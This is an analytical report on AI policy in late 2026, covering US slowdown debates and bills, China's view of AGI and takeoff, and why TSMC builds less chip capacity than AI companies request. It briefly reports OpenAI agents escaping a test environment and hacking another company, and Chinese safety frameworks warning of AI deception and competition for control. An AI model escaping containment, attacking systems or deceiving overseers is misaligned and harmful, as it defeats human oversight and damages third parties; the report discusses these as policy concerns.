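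Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay calling for a global slowdown. In July a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Elon Musk replied that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI also agreed, and said the company would delay going public until 2027 because of safety concerns. Delaying a share sale is a bigger sacrifice than posting support, though companies also do it for commercial reasons.

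David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and now co-chair of his council of science advisers, answered that any company frightened by its unreleased models could slow down on its own. He accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and said they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a cyberattack. Bessent told a House committee that the companies were asking for an exemption from liability and should not get one. FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* points out that Amodei had asked for something narrower, a waiver for certain safety conversations between companies, although OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill to limit liability.

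Sacks is right about dangers from a single company's model, because that company can decline to release it. His argument is much weaker if the danger comes from the race between companies. Suppose three companies are level and one stops for six months. If an intelligence explosion was about to begin at all three, it now begins at the other two, and the cautious company has lost its influence with very little benefit. Liability has a similar weakness, because it deters a company only up to the amount the company can pay. It might work well for a $1 billion hack, but it would do little to deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company many times over or leave no courts to hear the case.

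In November Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which proposed legislation for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He opposed a general pause but proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

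Anthropic's conduct partly supports that charge. In October it was circulating a draft bill in Congress under which the government could block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a bill already in the House, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The waiting period in the November plan is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would hurt the leading company most.

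Garcia says technology executives privately phone the president when they learn of a policy they dislike, and that the policy is then changed or dropped. These may not be the same executives who publicly asked for a slowdown, but an official who has seen this happen might reasonably give the public appeals less weight.

### Congress by December 2026

Senators from both parties spent September negotiating over a "duty of care" for AI developers. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the proposal would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that companies were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft let the government block unsafe models and overrode state AI laws. Thune was also trying to revive a bill he had written with the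 Democrat Amy Klobuchar that would require companies to report serious risks and plan for them. Democrats wanted mandatory testing before release, but his text made it voluntary. The Senate left for the election recess in October without advancing a package.

The Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Many were angry about data centres, and voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them, so the poll doesn't show how many voters fear superintelligence.

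*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills under discussion as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act requires a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use.

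The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that directly addresses an intelligence explosion. It would let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Few legislators would include such a clause unless they thought AI could drive its own improvement. But most of the act would take effect only 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in mid-2028, after the date by which Lifland and colleagues expect AI to replace human AI researchers. The commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, so on their timeline it is the part of the act that would take effect soon enough to matter.

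Passing any of the three will be difficult. The Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. To override a Trump veto, they need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no consensus yet on what a final law would include or whether it should override state laws. Legislators also disagree about who should write it. One Democratic senator has proposed a select committee on AI, but Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, says taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz hopes the parties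 can agree on catastrophic risk.

### Whether demonstrations move officials more than forecasts

Mythos is the strongest evidence that officials respond to AI's demonstrated capabilities rather than to forecasts. Aschenbrenner and others had been forecasting AGI by 2027 for two years without much effect on policy. Within weeks of the Mythos announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had called in the heads of the largest banks. Bankers had worried about the payment system for years, but a model that could find its flaws made the worry urgent. In May Bessent spoke of a "step change" in the power of one model, according to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*, and by September he said his department had been working on safety "nonstop" since its release. Mueller reports that Bessent spent the months after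 April steering the administration away from a hands-off policy. The administration also showed interest that spring in discussing guardrails with China.

Demonstrations do not seem to be enough, however. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked a real company, which is much closer to a loss of control than anything Mythos did in April and should have had an even larger effect. Bessent met AI companies and banks about it, but Trump's response in September was the hoax post and then the accord, which is weaker than the export controls of June.

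Congress seems to have reacted to a warning. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted that AI could lead to human extinction. The post drew more than 150 million views. Legislators and aides told Sanger and Volz that until that week many members had seen AI mainly as a dispute over data centres. Proposals for investigations and new committees followed within days. But the post might have drawn little attention if the agents had not escaped in July, and members were also facing an election in which AI was unpopular, so the response is not clear evidence that Congress acts on forecasts.

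The survey can't settle the matter, because the respondents all answered after Mythos and nobody had asked them the same questions before.

The record better fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which a demonstration prompts officials to act on the specific harm it shows if dealing with that harm is their job. Mythos showed that AI could break into banks, so the Treasury secretary acted, and the government got a clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not get a plan for AI that automates AI research, because Mythos had not shown that AI could do so. The narrower version would also explain why the agents' escape had less effect, since no department is responsible for AI systems that get out of control.

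If this is right, people who expect an intelligence explosion can't count on dramatic incidents to persuade Washington of it, because the government will respond to hacks and escapes with rules about those specific problems. A demonstration of the loop itself would look more like METR's estimate, in a partly redacted analysis, that AI had caused most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. That kind of evidence involves no victims, and no department is clearly responsible for acting on it.

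## Whether China's leaders expect a rapid takeoff

The public evidence suggests that China's leaders see AGI as part of a long programme of national development, with little sign that they expect takeoff within a few years. They do want to lead the world in AI, and in November 2026 the Communist Party's main theory journal published a warning about an "intelligence explosion". American arguments for racing to superintelligence, however, usually assume that China is racing to it too.

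### Two readings of the same policies

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a research group in Washington, Johnson (2025) argues that China's government is pursuing AGI in earnest. Johnson cites official documents from a 2017 national AI plan to the "AI+" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. Between those plans, Beijing's city government backed an institute for AGI research in 2020 and adopted measures in 2023 for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province held an AGI competition with more than 300 teams, and Shanghai launched an AGI programme in April 2025. Johnson thinks adoption and advanced research support each other, because adoption brings in money and political legitimacy while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology.

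Cambridge professor Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and independent researcher Kristy Loke had argued the opposite a month earlier in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent, and see today's methods as a promising step towards it but probably not enough. They see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They say the government wants AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) similarly told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want a powerful general-purpose technology rather than AGI.

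The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because Johnson mostly shows that China wants AGI, while Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke mostly show that it isn't in a hurry. The AI+ plan has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. According to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean report from November 2026, the plan calls for new AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A government that expected superintelligence in 2028 would have little reason to set an adoption target for 2030. So even if Johnson is right about every document, that doesn't show that Chinese leaders think takeoff is near.

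Adoption might also be a route to AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how state-funded institutes and Huawei are putting AI into the city's factories and public services, and building a "social simulator" of city life. The researchers behind the project believe that AI has to learn from a real environment to become general. Officials who share this theory would promote adoption because they want AGI, so a budget full of factory projects doesn't prove that officials are indifferent to AGI. But learning from factories depends on the speed of physical processes, so this feedback loop would probably be much slower than one made of software alone.

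*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the best description is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. If CNAS is right, this mix explains why both readings find support. A city government may be funding AGI research while a ministry promotes factory software and a start-up founder hopes to build superintelligence, and a writer can quote any of them as representing China.

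### What leaders have said, and what the words mean

Translators usually render the Chinese term 通用人工智能 as "AGI", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks rather than one. ChatGPT is general-purpose AI in this sense, though few people would have called it AGI when it came out.

The ambiguity matters most for a spring 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, where China's leaders first used the term. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged a debate about the episode in early 2025 between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic". The Believer points out that the whole world was then talking about human-level AI. The Skeptic replies that state media usually explain such announcements afterwards, and that a *People's Daily* article a couple of months later contrasted the term with "specialized AI" and said general-purpose AI was in its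 early stages. The Skeptic's argument seems stronger, since the Party's own newspaper used the more modest meaning.

Some of Johnson's evidence has the same weakness. Officials at a June 2025 industry ministry meeting were told to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", where "general" only means not built for one industry. Johnson concedes that Xi Jinping didn't use the term AGI in his 2018 Politburo speech on AI, but thinks the speech presupposed the ambition to build it. He also says the AI+ plan "effectively" made applied AGI a national benchmark, but he infers this from the plan's targets for devices and agents. The local programmes are better evidence, especially the Beijing institute, whose stated aim is to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.

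Xi made his most striking remarks at another Politburo session, in April 2025, a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. In Johnson's translation, he urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Chinese phrase (占领先机、赢得优势) contains no word for "decisive". It means something closer to getting a head start and gaining an edge, which a leader might equally say about electric cars, so it doesn't show that Xi believes AI will bring a decisive advantage. He also called for progress in basic theory, and for software and hardware that China controls. He plainly thinks AI matters a great deal to national power, but we can't tell from the speech whether he expects AI to improve itself.

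### What companies say and where the money goes

The founders of China's AI companies are much less ambiguous. ChinaTalk quotes Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek as saying "Our destination is AGI" and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot as calling AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Tang Jie of Zhipu spoke of research on superintelligence and how to align it. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, went further and called AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Johnson takes Wu's remark as a sign of what the Party-state now believes, but it is weak evidence of that. Executives say such things to investors and recruits, and at about the same time as the start-up founders made their remarks, Robin Li of Baidu said the best AI was still far from AGI.

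Wu had earlier said he wanted AGI because it would be able to do more than 80% of what humans can do and, since wages make up half of world GDP, would create the world's largest industry. Someone could believe this and expect AI to become a very large market without suddenly shifting power between states.

China's spending in early 2025 suggested that its leaders did not expect a rapid takeoff, and spending is harder to fake than a speech. One industry ministry programme listed "AGI" alongside the metaverse and aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years, but spread it over robotics, new materials and much else. China added perhaps a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several giant clusters, but companies and local governments had scattered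 them among small ones. The Believer blames American export controls for the lack of large clusters. The Skeptic answers that anyone convinced that AGI was imminent would have pooled the chips China did have.

By late 2026 the spending gap looked less extreme. OhmyNews reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had arranged a $29.6 billion loan as it raised its capital spending to as much as $70 billion. That is close to the $77.8 billion Amazon spent in 2024. Tencent's second-quarter capital spending rose 176% from a year earlier. Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI infrastructure, and Wu said profit margins were a secondary goal. But daily use of ByteDance's Doubao models nearly tripled in the first half of 2026, and a company facing that kind of demand needs more data centres whatever it believes about takeoff.

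The companies' open releases are more informative. In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and global governance, Zhou Li (2026) praises Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu for publishing the weights of their latest models, so that anyone can download and run them. Moonshot did this in July with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Zhou describes AI as first of all an advanced human-made tool. A government that expected the first country with superintelligence to dominate the others would be unlikely to let its best companies share their work with the Americans. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a country that is behind has few secrets worth keeping and gains users by releasing its models openly. Still, American Affairs suggests that Americans should consider whether open models are a sincere strategic choice rather than a fallback after losing the race to the frontier.

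### Following fast instead of leading

A country that doubts the value of being first can become a fast follower, letting a rival lead and quickly copying the result. China's behaviour fits this strategy fairly well, but its leaders may not have chosen it, because a shortage of chips would produce much the same behaviour.

The leader pays for the experiments, most of which fail. When one succeeds, the follower learns that the idea works, and can often work out how from published research, open models, former employees or spies. It then trains its own version. To save time, its engineers can send the leader's model many questions and train their own model on the answers, a method called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb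 China's AI development* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said many AI companies use the method. The follower also needs enough chips to train its model and run it for its own users, which is why American export controls, including the November rule on renting chips abroad, hurt it.

Following takes fewer resources than leading, but the follower is always late. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese models have consistently been months behind on measures of general capability. This delay matters little for ordinary uses. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic system in July instead of January loses half a year of benefits and then has the same system as everyone else.

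Suppose, with invented numbers, that leading costs 100, following costs 30, and arriving six months late costs another 30 in lost benefits. Following is better by 40. Now add some chance that the leader will use its lead to dictate terms to everyone else, a loss of 10,000. Racing becomes the better choice if it would cut that chance by more than 0.4 percentage points. So a country that could win has good reason to follow only if it thinks a first-mover advantage would be small or too brief to use. But a country that expects a huge advantage and has too few chips to win might also follow, because it has no better option, so it is hard to infer China's beliefs from its strategy.

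A rapid takeoff would undermine fast following in several ways. First, a follower that stayed the same number of months behind would fall further behind in capability, because each month would bring more progress. In the earlier example, successive rounds of improvement take a year, six months, three months and so on. A follower that stays exactly six months behind is half a round behind after one year, a full round behind after a year and a half, and more than two rounds behind about four and a half months later.

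The follower would probably lose its sources as well. It can distill models because companies sell access to them, and it can learn from open research because companies publish it. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion might keep its best model to itself and use it for research, leaving theft as the main way to catch up. Even a stolen model would be less useful to a country with few chips. For example, the leader might be able to run a million copies of an automated researcher, and the follower only 100,000 copies of the same one.

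Theft is also the best reason to think that following could still work, because if spies could take each new model within days, the lag would shrink to days. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI" it has a clear path to being competitive, unless American laboratories greatly improve their security. CNAS recommends a similar strategy for the United States, advising it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first.

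Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one camp that expects rivals to imitate breakthroughs quickly and another that expects catching up to become slower and more expensive. A Chinese leader who expects quick imitation can accept alarming forecasts about AI without concluding that China must race.

### Chinese statements after the American warnings

In July 2026, two months before Amodei called for a slowdown, Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026) compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and calls it a new engine of economic growth. Xi said AI should be a "trusted tool" and always under human control. He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines", but he did not hint that the machines might soon improve themselves.

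On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, a magazine run by China's internet regulator published an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes* calls it one of the clearest accounts yet of how China assesses the dangers of AI, and finds no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen worried mainly about "hostile forces" using AI to spread rumours, steal data and threaten Party rule. *China avertizează asupra riscurilor AI* (Dima, 2026) reports that he named Claude Mythos and another American model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as new threats. He also argued that the side with better algorithms for finding targets could take the initiative on the battlefield. Like Bessent in Washington, Chen was responding to harms that AI had already shown it could cause and that fell within his job.

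A Foreign Ministry spokesman responded the next day to a question about Amodei's essay by warning against "fearmongering". The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The essay also called for continued limits on chip sales to China, so Beijing had reason to object whether or not it took the danger seriously. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would even look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power.

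Chinese regulators had described something close to an intelligence explosion a year earlier. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026) quotes the 2025 edition of their AI safety framework, which warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could lead AI to compete with humanity for control. The 2026 edition, published on the same day as the spokesman's remarks, added that AI was increasingly capable of deception. But some engineers at China's top laboratories told Mint that the threat felt distant, partly because their own models were behind.

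On 16 November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Translation is a problem here too, because some Chinese readers take the article's term (智能爆发) to mean a looser "intelligence burst". The article didn't call for slowing down, and may not signal a change of policy.

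Chinese companies had also begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Someone with those views could expect AI to automate research without expecting an intelligence explosion.

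In December senior Chinese experts discussed the American appeals for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, a member of the national advisory committee on AI, as saying that "Development is paramount". He did accept restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals or exceed their design limits. Gao had already written in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and ChinaTalk says he once briefed Xi. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called AI a human-built engineering system rather than an uncontrollable force of nature, and wanted evidence and markets to set its pace. But the moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, cautioned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

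These statements show a change in what Chinese officials and experts are willing to discuss, but not yet in what the government does, and none gives a date for takeoff. Refusing to slow down is weak evidence that leaders doubt a rapid takeoff, since a country that is behind might refuse because it takes the race seriously. The continued emphasis on adoption and open models is better evidence that Beijing doesn't expect a takeoff only one country can win.

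### What outsiders can't see

Nobody outside the leadership knows what Xi's advisers tell him in private. The survey of American practitioners promised them confidentiality, but a Chinese official might not trust such a promise. Public texts are written for particular audiences. Xi may stress cooperation to win over developing countries. Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier in charge of a central science commission, said that China would not join "unrestrained international competition", but he may have said so partly to calm Washington, as ChinaTalk's Believer suspects.

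Outsiders also can't rule out a secret project. Hannas and colleagues warned in 2025 that the United States and its allies had no reliable system for tracking China's AI progress. Satellite images can show a new data centre, but not whether it is running a shopping assistant or an automated researcher. Qian warns that Americans can also read too much into the evidence, mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements and single examples for the whole country. A provincial competition with "AGI" in its name is easy to misread this way.

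ChinaTalk suggested watching for the government or major investors to start concentrating resources while changing their tone in public. The tone has changed somewhat since then, but there is no public sign of a single national project. Another signal would be if Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all stopped publishing their best models within weeks of each other. One company might stop to make more money, but if all three did, it would be reasonable to suspect an order from Beijing.

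## Why chipmakers build less than AI companies ask for

An intelligence explosion would need a great many advanced chips, and almost all of them would have to come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other firms design, including Nvidia and Apple. AI companies have wanted more chips than TSMC can make for at least two years, and it was slow to build the extra factories, known as fabs. Even a chipmaker that mostly believed AI companies' forecasts could have good reason to build just as little, because it would bear most of the loss if the demand never came. TSMC's managers may therefore believe the forecasts more than their slow building suggests.

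### What TSMC spends and how far it falls short

On the January *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, gave the company's capital spending (money for buildings and equipment) for 2024 and 2025 and its totals for the last three and five years. The figures below for earlier years are calculated by subtraction from those he gave.

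| Year | TSMC's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2021 and 2022 together | about $66 billion |
| 2023 | about $30 billion |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion |
| 2026 | $60–64 billion (budget) |

For two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, TSMC spent less than it had before. Its 2026 budget began at $52–56 billion. TSMC raised it to $60–64 billion in July (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and left it there in October. But TSMC spent only $40.64 billion in the first nine months, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach the bottom of the range, it would have to spend at least $19 billion in the last quarter, up from $13.8 billion in the third.

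TSMC's increases in capital spending also look smaller when compared with its sales. Revenue grew 36% in 2025, to $122 billion, and TSMC expects it to grow 44% in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Capital spending was about a third of revenue in both 2024 and 2025, and will be about 35% in 2026 if TSMC spends the midpoint of its budget range. TSMC has mostly raised spending at about the same rate as sales, whereas a company that expected demand to explode in 2028 would probably raise spending well before its sales grew.

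TSMC's managers clearly expect AI to be very big. In January C. C. Wei, the chief executive, forecast that revenue from AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, would grow by 55–60% a year between 2024 and 2029, or roughly ninefold. In October he said growth might be even higher, according to 聯合新聞網's *駁泡沫論 魏哲家：AI需求無降溫跡象*. He calls AI a new industry and expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip on the way. But on the January and July calls, neither he nor Huang mentioned AI that improves itself. Wei spoke of AI bringing a productivity gain of 1% or 2% in TSMC's own fabs.

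In November 2025 Wei estimated that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times short of what its major customers planned to use (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC says advanced‑node capacity falls ‘about three times short’ of AI demand*, 2025). In July 2026 an analyst asked whether demand for the most advanced chips exceeded supply by more than the 30–50% he and his colleagues assumed. Wei wouldn't give a number but called the gap "very big". By October TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 (박, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*, 2026).

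The threefold figure measures what customers plan to use, which may be more than they end up buying. Wei said in July that he believed each of his customers was telling him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If three AI companies each honestly expect to win half of the same market and ask for enough chips to serve that half, together they ask for 150% of what the market needs. A chipmaker that took every forecast at face value would then build too much.

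So before the January call, TSMC's Wei spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. He asked for evidence that AI was helping their businesses, looked into their finances, and concluded that "they are very rich". TSMC also tracks the progress of data centres so that its chips won't sit in storage, and by October it had sent its own teams to inspect sites and power supplies in the United States. Even after the first round of checks, Wei said he was "very nervous", because spending more than $50 billion carelessly would be "a big disaster". When an analyst asked whether the industry could have three to five good years in a row, he said he didn't know.

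TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was more sceptical when he spoke at the opening of a fab in Japan in February 2024. *TSMC Customers Request Construction of Additional AI Chip Fabs*, by T0@st, relays a Nikkei Asia report of his remarks. Chang said customers used to talk about tens of thousands of wafers (the silicon discs on which fabs make chips), but some now said they needed three, five or ten whole fabs. "Well, I can hardly believe that one," he said. He guessed that the real need was somewhere between tens of thousands of wafers and tens of fabs.

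By October 2026 TSMC had nearly 20 facilities in development, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). Chang's disbelief looks mistaken in hindsight, but the comparison is loose because these facilities will serve all of TSMC's customers and include plants that only package chips.

### Why a firm might build less than it expects to sell

A fab takes two to three years to build. Wei said in January that the money TSMC was about to spend would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, and that he was planning for 2028 and 2029. A new generation of chip technology takes five to seven years to go from development to full production. TSMC can't wait for proof of demand the way a government might wait for proof of danger, because a fab started after the proof arrives will open years late.

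Fabs are also very expensive. In July Wei announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which he said would probably pay for four or more plants, so each might cost as much as $25 billion. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that nearly all of a contract chipmaker's costs are fixed costs like these. If orders fall and a fab sits idle, the company saves little because it has already spent most of the money.

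TSMC also cannot easily turn a fab to another use. It does convert equipment from one generation of chips to the next, and it can shift some work between neighbouring generations, which helps when one kind of chip sells badly and another sells well. This would help much less if AI demand collapsed, because high-performance computing, the category that includes AI, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

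Economists have a standard rule for this kind of decision. They call it the newsvendor rule, after a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's papers before he knows how many people will want one. Let Cu be the profit lost on each unit the firm could have sold but didn't build, and Co the loss on each unit that it builds and can't sell. Adding one more unit is worthwhile if the chance that someone will buy it, times Cu, is greater than the chance that nobody will, times Co. The firm should therefore build up to the lowest level of demand Q for which

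P(demand ≤ Q) ≥ Cu / (Cu + Co).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Cu is 30 and Co is 60, so the ratio is one third. Demand has a 50% chance of being 100, a 30% chance of being 200 and a 20% chance of being 500. The chance that demand is 100 or less is 50%, more than one third, so the firm builds 100. Each of the next 100 units would be as likely to stand idle as to sell, so building it would bring an expected gain of 15 and an expected loss of 30.

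Average demand in this example is 210, so the chipmaker builds less than half of what it expects customers to want. It gave a 20% chance to demand five times its capacity, but an AI company that saw only how much was built might conclude that the chipmaker had ignored its forecast.

If the firm becomes much more optimistic and the chances change to 30%, 30% and 40%, it builds 200, because the chance that demand is 100 or less is now below one third. It still doesn't build 500, even though it considers demand of 500 the most likely outcome. It would build 500 only if it put the chance of that demand above two thirds, because only then would the expected gain on the last units exceed the expected loss.

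Customers can change how much the firm builds without changing anyone's beliefs. If prepaying for part of the capacity cuts the firm's loss on an idle unit from 60 to 20, the ratio rises to 30/50, or 0.6, and the firm builds 200 under its original beliefs. For it to build 500, customers would have to cover at least seven-eighths of the original loss, cutting it to 7.5 or less. An AI company that was nearly certain of an intelligence explosion should be willing to do this if it had the money, because it would expect to use all the chips. Large prepayments would therefore be good evidence of what AI companies believe, and much stronger evidence than requests for ten fabs at someone else's risk.

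A chipmaker can therefore build for low demand even when it thinks high demand is more likely. In the example, a firm that gave demand of 500 a 66% chance and demand of 100 a 34% chance would still build only 100. An observer who saw only its fabs couldn't distinguish it from a firm that thought demand of 500 was impossible.

The invented numbers in the example favour caution. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was about 66%. If TSMC lost the full production cost of each idle unit, the other 34%, the ratio would be about two thirds, twice the example's ratio. TSMC would then build 200 under the first set of beliefs, and 500 if it thought there was more than a 34% chance of demand for that many. The rule by itself justifies less caution than Wei's nervousness suggests. But this calculation assumes that TSMC could build much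 more without lowering its prices, which is doubtful.

### Market power, past cycles and shortages

A company with no strong rival can profit from a shortage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that TSMC sells 100 units at a price of 100 each, and that each costs 34 to make. Its profit is 6,600. If it built enough capacity to make 120 units but had to cut the price to 85 to sell them all, its profit would fall to 6,120, even with no fabs idle.

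There is some evidence that TSMC benefits in this way. Huang said in January that high demand and a "disciplined approach" to capacity kept the fabs full, which supported profits. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites industry sources who thought the October call showed that TSMC was becoming more open about asserting its bargaining power.

But TSMC hasn't charged all it could. *TSMC chief says AI chip demand will outpace supply for years* (Cabili, 2026) reports that at the shareholders' meeting in June, Wei admitted he envied memory chipmakers' 80% gross margins but said he would never copy their sudden price increases. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average price per wafer had risen by about 20% in each of the last two years. Part of that came from selling newer and more expensive chips, and Huang said that price increases had only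 covered inflation. If TSMC were deliberately restricting supply, it would also have little reason to convert old equipment and hurry new fabs, as it is doing. It seems more likely that TSMC would like to sell more but loses little by adding capacity late, because its customers have no other supplier.

Managers may also remember earlier booms. In past chip shortages, every firm built at once, and the new fabs opened together and created a glut. Stratechery attributes TSMC's increase in spending in 2021 to Covid-era shortages and a belief in 5G. An analyst recalled in January that TSMC planned that year to spend $100 billion over three years, and the figures in the table add up to about $96 billion. TSMC was well into this expansion when ChatGPT appeared, so TSMC's managers had reason to be wary of starting another for another exciting technology.

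Some of the limits are physical. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) explain that TSMC is short of clean rooms, the dust-free halls it must finish before installing any machines. Cabili reports that slow environmental permits and a lack of skilled construction workers have delayed work in Arizona. In July Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks in TSMC's expansion, but by October TSMC described the supply of equipment as tight. Wei attributed July's budget increase first to rising demand and second to higher tool prices, so part of the increase did not buy extra equipment.

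These shortages help explain why TSMC can't catch up quickly in 2026, but not why its spending fell in 2023 and 2024, when Wei and Huang were not yet trying to expand as fast as they could. Caution and the lack of a strong rival better explain that drop.

Other firms in the supply chain face different risks. Nvidia doesn't own the fabs that make its chips, so it can ask for more capacity while bearing much less of the cost if a fab stands idle. ASML, the Dutch company that leads the market in chipmaking machines, has a well-filled order book for 2028, and some customers want to order for 2029 and 2030, according to onvista's *TSMC trotz Rekordgewinn mit verhaltenem Ausblick* (2026). Early orders reduce the risk of expanding, though less than advance payments would. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced more capacity for its most advanced machines in 2028.

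Memory makers have to choose which kind of memory to produce as well as how much. Chiam and colleagues estimate that the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators uses about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Its much better margins used to make up for this, but the shortage has raised margins on ordinary memory to about the same level. A memory maker could be convinced that AI will transform the world and still prefer to sell ordinary memory in 2026, unless AI companies offer more.

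### TSMC's critics and the fall in chip shares

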